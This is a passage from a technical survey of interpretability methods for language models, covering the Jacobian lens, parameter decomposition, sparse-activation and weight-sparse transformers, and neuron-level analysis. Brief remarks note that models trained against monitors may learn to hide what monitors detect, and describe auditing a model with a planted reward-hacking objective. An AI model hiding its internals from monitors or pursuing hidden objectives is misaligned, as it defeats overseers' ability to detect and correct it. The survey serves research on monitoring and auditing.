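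Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simple monitors work only for a limited time. Developers who train or select models against a monitor's warnings may end up with models that hide what the monitor detects. Deeper understanding could let them correct the cause instead.

DeepMind's experiments are evidence against one method of finding parts, but they don't settle this dispute, because other parts might be more useful. Researchers on the ambitious side have yet to show that complete understanding of a large model is possible. The pragmatic approach gives up the strongest guarantee people wanted from interpretability. Researchers can use a proxy task to test whether a method finds a planted objective, but success doesn't rule out other hidden objectives in the model.

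### Probes and the Jacobian lens

Several tools can read activations without a dictionary trained to reconstruct them. Linear probes are the simplest, and DeepMind's results suggest that developers could use them to monitor for harmful requests with little compute. Probes can replace SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available, but they can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label.

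The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, looks for words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final layer's stream at that token and each later one, $t'$. They then averaged the results over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

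$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the earlier layer, as if $J_\ell$ changed nothing. This works reasonably well near the end of the network but badly in earlier layers.

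In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. At a word in the middle of the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the model wrote neither number.

### The J-space

The J-lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction at every layer. Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The J-space is the set of points that can be made by adding a small number of these directions in non-negative amounts. It is therefore a kind of dictionary, but its entries come from the vocabulary instead of from training to reconstruct activations. The part of an activation in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance at every layer.

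Gurnee's team tested whether this small part matters more than the rest. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

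Without using the J-lens, they then derived directions for the same concepts from the model's activations when someone asked it about each one. Only 6–7% of the variance in a typical direction lay in the J-space. Swapping that part worked 59% of the time, while swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, worked 5% of the time.

Because the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words, it isn't very surprising that they control what the model reports. Two-step questions are a better test. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to identify France without saying so. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at the company's request, points out that swapping the unspoken country in the middle layers changed answers more effectively than swapping the capital. This counts against the idea that "France" works only because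 its direction resembles the one for "Paris". However, when the reviewer tried both swaps on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, they were about equally effective on some prompts.

The J-lens also looks useful for audits. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, like the one in the auditing game, it showed the words "reward" and "bias". The reviewer was impressed, since people had needed a lot of work to find that objective, but warned that training a model on a narrow goal might make it represent that goal unusually often.

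The J-lens can't fully replace an SAE because it has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several words. The reviewer expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, but also more noise and more unimportant ones. The J-lens requires fewer resources, though, and the reviewer's version for Qwen needed only 25 short prompts.

The lens also can't show that a model lacks some piece of information. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a story set in the past, "past" never appeared in the lens, although the model used the right tense. The word appeared only when they asked when the story took place. A model may therefore be acting on a concept that doesn't appear in the lens. The lens shows which concepts are present but not how the model computed them, so it doesn't replace circuit tracing.

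For now, the reviewer recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. A reader who commented on the review tested the method on a model that silently followed hints. The method scored 0.746 at detecting this hidden behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

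Other tools train a language model to describe activations in words. Barez and colleagues discuss LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model to do this. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced another method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses text where an SAE uses latents, so one model describes an activation and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

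A sentence can express things that a single vocabulary token can't, such as doubt about a particular claim. That could make these tools much more convenient than an SAE for exploring an unfamiliar model. But a fluent description can be wrong. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh objects that the describing model may hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Rebuilding the activation is a partial check, since a description that left out most of the information would produce a poor reconstruction. It doesn't check each statement separately, so a description with a false detail could still produce a good one.

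These models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. The reader who tested the J-lens had trained several of them for the same task, and they gave the same answer every time when the data differed from their training examples. It is therefore best to treat their descriptions as suggestions to test with a probe or an intervention, as the DeepMind team now does with SAEs.

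## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

SAEs, probes, the J-lens and written descriptions all start from a model's activations. Activations are the inputs and results of each step, and the weights compute the results from the inputs. A researcher who finds a "Texas" direction in the residual stream knows that the model has represented Texas, but not which weights wrote it there or which will read it.

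Transcoders come closer, but a transcoder is a different network from the layer it replaces, usually a much wider one, so it can produce similar outputs in a different way. Its latents also don't correspond to particular weights in the model, so an engineer can't tell from them which weights to edit. In early 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that splitting activations into features layer by layer "may not be the way to go" and proposed splitting the weights instead.

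This can only work if a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the company's later work on the idea, gives the example of weights that encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If such weights exist, removing them shouldn't affect the network's responses to prompts unrelated to Paris.

### The first two methods

Braun and colleagues at Apollo introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). APD splits a network into parameter components, each a full set of weights for the network. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights and to be simple, meaning that each spans few layers and has low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes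 to the output, then runs the network with only the top $k$ components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

APD worked on toy networks, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why it was impractical for anything larger. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, and a bad choice produces the wrong components. Gradients also often give poor estimates of what removing a component would do.

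Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. SPD replaces the fixed $k$ with a trained function that predicts each subcomponent's importance on each input, from 0 to 1. It tests these predictions by ablation, multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between its importance $g$ and 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions so that the output stays the same under these ablations. A penalty on the importances stops the function from marking everything as important.

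SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network the researchers tried, up to small errors. In one of them, a layer passed two numbers on unchanged. A transcoder could split such a layer into more and more latents for particular combinations of the two numbers. SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for the layer.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then adapted SPD to transformers and found subcomponents in GPT-2 Small for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". But random ablations were too weak a test for language models, which led to a third method.

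### The four aims of VPD

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Like SPD, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

On an input $x$, subcomponent $c$ computes the dot product $V_c \cdot x$ and outputs $U_c$ scaled by the result. So it reads along the direction $V_c$ and writes along the direction $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

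Training has four aims:

1. The subcomponents add up to the original weights. A remainder term holds any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. As few subcomponents as possible matter on any input.
3. The ones that matter are enough to produce the output, whichever of the others one keeps, weakens or removes.
4. Each subcomponent is simple.

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two unrelated mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in a batch on which a subcomponent matters. This grows slightly faster than $n$, so splitting the subcomponent in two lowers the total penalty. Up to a constant factor, one subcomponent that matters on 500 tokens has a penalty of about 4,480, while two that matter on 250 each have a combined penalty of about 3,990.

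### A matrix with two inputs

Suppose a layer consists of one small matrix, which splits into its two columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Input A is (1, 0) and gives the output (2, 0). Input B is (0, 1) and gives (1, 3). On A, the second subcomponent reads 0, so it writes nothing whether it is on, off or at half strength. Only the first subcomponent matters on A, and only the second matters on B. This decomposition meets all four aims.

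Another input, C, is (1, 1), and its output is (3, 3). Both subcomponents matter on C, but a decomposition could memorise the answer and seem to need only one. It could add a third subcomponent that reads (½, ½) and writes (3, 3), and a fourth that is the negative of the third, so the sum is still $W$. It could then mark only the third as important on C. Keeping only the third gives (3, 3), as does keeping all four.

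Removing only the fourth subcomponent exposes the trick, because the output doubles to (6, 6). Random ablations expose it less clearly. Multiplying the first, second and fourth subcomponents by random numbers between 0 and 1 gives an output of (3, 3) on average, with an average squared error of about 2.7, while the worst choice of multipliers gives a squared error of 18.

The gap grows with the number of subcomponents. If 50 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each raise some value by 1 and another 50 each lower it by 1, random ablations typically change the total by about 3, but removing all the ones that lower it changes the total by 50. VPD therefore trains on both random ablations and adversarial ones, which a second optimiser adjusts to change the model's output as much as possible.

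An unrestricted search for damaging ablations would be too strict a test, though. In a network with superposition, those 100 subcomponents could each be sound and cause only a little interference, which normally cancels out. When they evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser apply the same ablation to a whole batch of texts, so that it finds faults that affect many inputs and can't exploit the noise in one. They have not settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

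### How well the pieces reproduce a language model

The team applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, decomposing all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 stayed in use, fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. On average, 205 mattered at each token.

The table gives the model's loss when different sets of subcomponents run without the remainder term. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

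| What runs | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents are nearly equivalent to the model, but keeping only those marked as important on each token gives a much weaker model. Adversarial ablations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents do far more damage, which shows that some combinations of them matter a great deal. The team measured the damage as the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after the optimiser had taken 20 steps to find a damaging ablation, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

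The team also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With each method's usual training, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. VPD is trained on the model's final output, but transcoders are normally trained on the output of each layer. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD, and one set raised the loss by 0.23, compared with VPD's 0.42.

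However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Those trained on the original activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when run on activations with those errors, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. This is good evidence that the transcoders had learned partly to compensate for one another instead of imitating each layer. The comparison was also uneven because the VPD run used about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders used 500 million.

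The team compared how interpretable the parts were by showing a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, then asking it to pick the odd one out. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained on the final output, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1, which had added a lot of noise.

### Splitting and repeatability

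Larger SAEs tend to split their latents into narrower ones. VPD's third aim should prevent this, because a narrow subcomponent that handles one kind of input has to work correctly even when the general subcomponents it duplicates are also on, as the example with input C showed. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

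The team also checked how often a part in a small dictionary matched more than one part in a larger one. In a small transcoder, 57% of the latents did, compared with only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than the steady number of subcomponents in use, because subcomponents from different VPD runs seldom resemble each other closely, and a subcomponent with no match can't have two.

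One problem is that VPD finds different subcomponents when it is run with different random seeds. The best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.52 for the directions they read, while ordinary single-layer transcoders reached 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, VPD could still explain how a model computes something, but its subcomponents would be only one of many valid ways to divide the model into parts.

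### Attention heads as polysemantic units

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, since each head has its own weights. But a head, like a neuron, can be polysemantic, contributing to several unrelated behaviours, and a single behaviour can be spread over several heads. Researchers have struggled to address this with methods that decompose activations. VPD decomposes attention matrices the same way as other weight matrices, and its subcomponents can extend across all the heads in a layer.

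A head's attention score is the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from an earlier one. Once VPD has split the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$, the combined matrix splits into pairs of subcomponents:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}\cdot U_{K,c'}\big)\,V_{K,c'}^\top.$$

This leaves out a rotation that accounts for the distance between the tokens. Each term describes how one query subcomponent interacts with one key subcomponent, so researchers can follow a single behaviour through all the heads.

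In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher would probably label it a "previous token head". The team traced this behaviour mainly to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which matter on nearly every token. When they removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in this head and every other head that had attended to them strongly.

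The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. The "previous token head" is one of the heads involved, so it takes part in at least two behaviours, both of which also involve other heads. Ablating the whole head would affect both behaviours but leave much of each intact.

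A third behaviour links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". One head does most of this, and another does a smaller part. The detector is crude, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### The princess and her crown

For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would produce this answer with everything else removed, and found six. They form two pathways. One carries information about being female from "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other detects the verb and makes certain pronouns more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

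The circuit is incomplete, because adversarially ablating the remaining subcomponents reduces the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" when no others are active, but they don't suppress other pathways that favour different words. When the team required the circuit to withstand adversarial ablation, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the ablation still reduced the probability to 0.443. The team didn't try to explain all 150.

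The result casts doubt on many small circuits that researchers have found by removing everything outside them at once. The six-part circuit did better at its task than the full model, which is a reason for suspicion. It still reflected something real, because its two pathways were almost the same as the strongest two in the larger circuit. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his".

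The circuit also shows that VPD's subcomponents can be polysemantic. One subcomponent in the first pathway is active on female names and text about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps particularly scientific ones.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent carries out one identifiable step, an engineer should be able to change that step without retraining the model. The team tested this on emoticons, using a subcomponent that is active on their first characters, such as the colon in ":)". They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with one that makes "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The subcomponent is mostly inactive on colons outside emoticons, where making "o" more likely would have damaged ordinary text.

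The team also trained LoRA edits to do the same thing. With ten training examples, LoRA changed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but affected unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both measures. The researchers admit that they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Editing by hand may therefore be useful when there are few examples to train on, but the experiment doesn't show how often a behaviour has subcomponents like these.

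### Cost and larger models

VPD takes a lot of compute for the size of model it has explained. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model itself. Training the decomposition took a quarter as many tokens as training the model, and each step ran the model several times to find adversarial ablations. Several settings also need careful tuning for each new model.

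The explanations are also incomplete. The circuits show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the circuit alone. The team also has to assemble mechanisms that span several matrices from their subcomponents afterwards, and its method misses mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens.

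The first outside test on larger models went badly. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on one matrix from each of three models and used a similar odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 0.20. They compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD):

| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
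| Qwen 3 8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

They also removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the effects were confined to that feature. On Qwen, removing VPD subcomponents was no more precise than removing random ones, while removing ASPD subcomponents was 6.7 times as precise.

Cao and colleagues blame VPD's reliance on the model's final output, which gives a weak training signal for a matrix deep inside a large network. That is plausible, but adding a local signal to VPD improved its scores only slightly. The team also had an interest in its own method doing better, and it trained on 2 billion tokens, far fewer than the original VPD run used. Researchers with more experience tuning VPD might get better results.

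ASPD works at this scale partly because it goes back to using activations. It trains something like an SAE alongside the weight subcomponents and uses each latent to switch one subcomponent on or off. Its training objective doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix or to withstand arbitrary ablations. Those requirements were VPD's main protection against splitting and memorised answers, so ASPD may have the same problems as SAEs. It is still unknown whether a large model's weights can be split into interpretable pieces that meet VPD's requirements.

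## Training models whose parts are readable from the start

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all train something new to explain a finished network, so researchers must check whether the explanation matches the original. They could avoid this by training a network whose neurons and weights are easy to read. Cammarata reports that ordinary architectural improvements were enough to make InceptionV1 readable. Researchers working on language models have tried more drastic changes, which have usually reduced performance or required more computing power.

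### SoLU and competition between neurons

Before Anthropic turned to SAEs, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried giving the MLP layers a new activation function, SoLU. Ordinary activation functions treat each neuron separately, but SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so if many neurons are active at once, each gets a small fraction and SoLU shrinks them all. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. SoLU turns them into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which have lengths 1.42 and 0.5. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

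With SoLU alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The team fixed this by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activations and rescales them to a standard size. The new models then matched ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

Three of the researchers compared neurons by looking at text that strongly activated each one, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. The gap was smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers, where 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones passed. The researchers suggested that neurons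 in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

Layer normalisation also undoes much of what SoLU does. SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalisation turns both vectors into (1, 1, −1, −1), so the shrinking has no effect on later layers. When SoLU shrinks a feature spread over several neurons, normalisation can therefore scale it back up. The researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron for the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples and found that weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and he knew which examples were which, but he thought the difference was too large for bias to explain.

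So SoLU seems to have hidden some features instead of giving them neurons of their own. Elhage and colleagues still considered it an improvement, because they could now understand many early-layer neurons that had baffled them. They also took the results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when normalisation restored them. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because normalisation can also improve training for other reasons. The team later became less confident in its interpretability test because the test covered only each neuron's strongest activations.

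### Holding almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead of the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They began with dense matrices and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

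A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which the researchers call channels. This discourages spreading a concept over many channels or using several neurons where one would do. Individual channels also become worth reading, because rotating the axes of the residual stream, which is harmless in an ordinary transformer, would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones.

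The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a list with one bracket or two. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel) that could still perform it when every other node was fixed at its average activation over the training data. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges.

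Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers disabled only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

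1. The model turns the opening token, `("` or `('`, into numbers in the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process these numbers. One produces a positive signal for either kind of mark, so it detects an opening quotation mark. The other produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark, and copies the signal for its type.
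4. A positive signal makes `")` more likely as the next token and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

Suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and 20 other tokens a score of 0. The opening mark then gets $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or about 88%, of the head's attention. If the signal for type is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.88 or −0.88, which is enough to distinguish the two types.

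This explanation is much more complete than those from the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It includes the reason the head attends to the opening mark, and it has no error nodes. The four main components (two neurons and two attention channels) have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. However, some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so even this circuit has polysemantic parts.

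The circuit for counting brackets is a tougher test, because it can be used to predict the model's mistakes. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

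These successes come from circuits that the researchers chose because they looked simple, and each circuit took about a day to interpret. The researchers could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### What readability costs

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, because the model can arrange its connections in more ways and each neuron has fewer of them. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than even small commercial models have.

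Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, for both training and use. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights don't fit the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for those blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The researchers expect to make training more efficient, but they think sparse models of this kind can never match dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls having to train a new model a downside, but one they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

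Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* reports a much smaller overhead for a different design, in which every prediction has to pass through a layer of concepts that people can understand. The company describes this overhead as small and fixed. In a forum post about the company's model, *Steerling-8B*, a critic objects that only the final hidden states go through this layer, and that training units to match labels could make a model look interpretable when the named concepts don't drive its decisions. Even if the concepts do determine the output, the design doesn't show how the earlier layers compute them.

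### When pruning misleads

Sparse training removes the need for a second model with its own latents, but a pruned network also differs from the original. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on children's stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models do. Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits worked the way the full models did.

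He first invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, pruning must have created that behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

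Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The model can choose the pronoun that matches the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's gender. Both rules work if the two people always have different genders, as they did in the examples Drori used for pruning. The full model also did well when the genders were the same, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got those cases almost entirely wrong, which shows that they were using the second name.

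Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. His results show that circuit size alone is a poor measure of success, but they therefore don't show that the quotation mark circuit is wrong. The bracket circuit's correct predictions about the full model are good evidence for it. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommended removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, which is also how VPD's developers found the gaps in their six-part circuit for "her".

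### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it can't show how much of the whole model people could understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead studied when individual nonzero weights in MLP layers matter. They removed a weight, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing that text.

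To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, while restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009. The rule then accounts for 80% of the effect and its opposite for 10%. They accepted a rule if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, its opposite accounted for at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half the text.

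| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on the original text | Weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it doesn't depend on choosing a task or pruning a circuit. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short rule for when they matter, and the rules that were found don't describe what a weight contributes to the computation. Some of the weights without a rule may make sense only in combination with others, which this test would miss.

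### Wide layers with few active neurons

Bricken's team at Anthropic found that neurons stayed polysemantic even when very few were allowed to be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) had more success by combining this restriction with much wider layers. Its five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and keeps only the eight most active for each token.

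A language model described a sample of neurons and used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron would be active on new examples. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 67% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss, which is a moderate increase. Among the models the team trained, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Nobody has shown that this holds for large models trained on varied text.

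The team also used the model to produce polysemantic neurons on purpose. They trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, often with unrelated roles. One combined sparse neurons that predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing when a narrow layer has to reproduce the output of a wider one. However, the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse layer and ordinary networks aren't, so the experiment can't show that polysemantic neurons usually arise this way.

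Models like this also help test other methods, because researchers know exactly which vector each neuron writes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of latents and of active latents per token. The closest transcoder latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true vectors, compared with 0.47 for the SAE. So SAEs can miss a model's actual parts even when the data has the structure they assume.

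### Linking sparse models to existing ones

The main objection to training readable models is that people need to understand the models they already use. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share many mechanisms. They found that the two kinds tend to do badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. The bracket-counting mistake also carried over to dense models. These results are some evidence of shared mechanisms, but models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

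The team tried a more direct link by training a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before every attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training pushes the models to give nearly the same prediction when a computation starts in one, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other.

To test the link, the researchers found the channel in a sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They made a similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, far smaller than the models people want to explain.

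Bridges also weaken the best argument for sparse training. The researchers point out that a bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Anyone who uses a bridge to explain a dense model must trust the translation and show that the dense model computes its answers the way the sparse one does. Matching activations at every layer is stricter than matching outputs, but the two models could still compute differently within each layer.

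A milder option is to alter an existing model. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a trained language model so that each attention head attends only to specific tokens. The fine-tuned model's performance stayed close to the original's, and its attribution graphs became simpler. This makes attention easier to follow, but the MLP neurons may be as hard to read as before.

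For now, sparse models are more convincing as small systems for studying mechanisms and testing other methods than as explanations of the models in use. Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text about an important subject, such as deception, to save computing power. That could make the method practical for a large model, but the explanation might not hold for kinds of deception missing from the training text.

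## The 2026 return to neurons in language models

Researchers would have less reason to train special readable models, or to decompose ordinary ones, if the neurons of ordinary language models were already readable. In 2023 this looked unlikely. A project at OpenAI used language models to explain another language model's neurons, and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks researchers can understand most neurons in current models. Between November 2025 and November 2026, teams at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic published evidence in favour of studying neurons directly.

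### The older evidence

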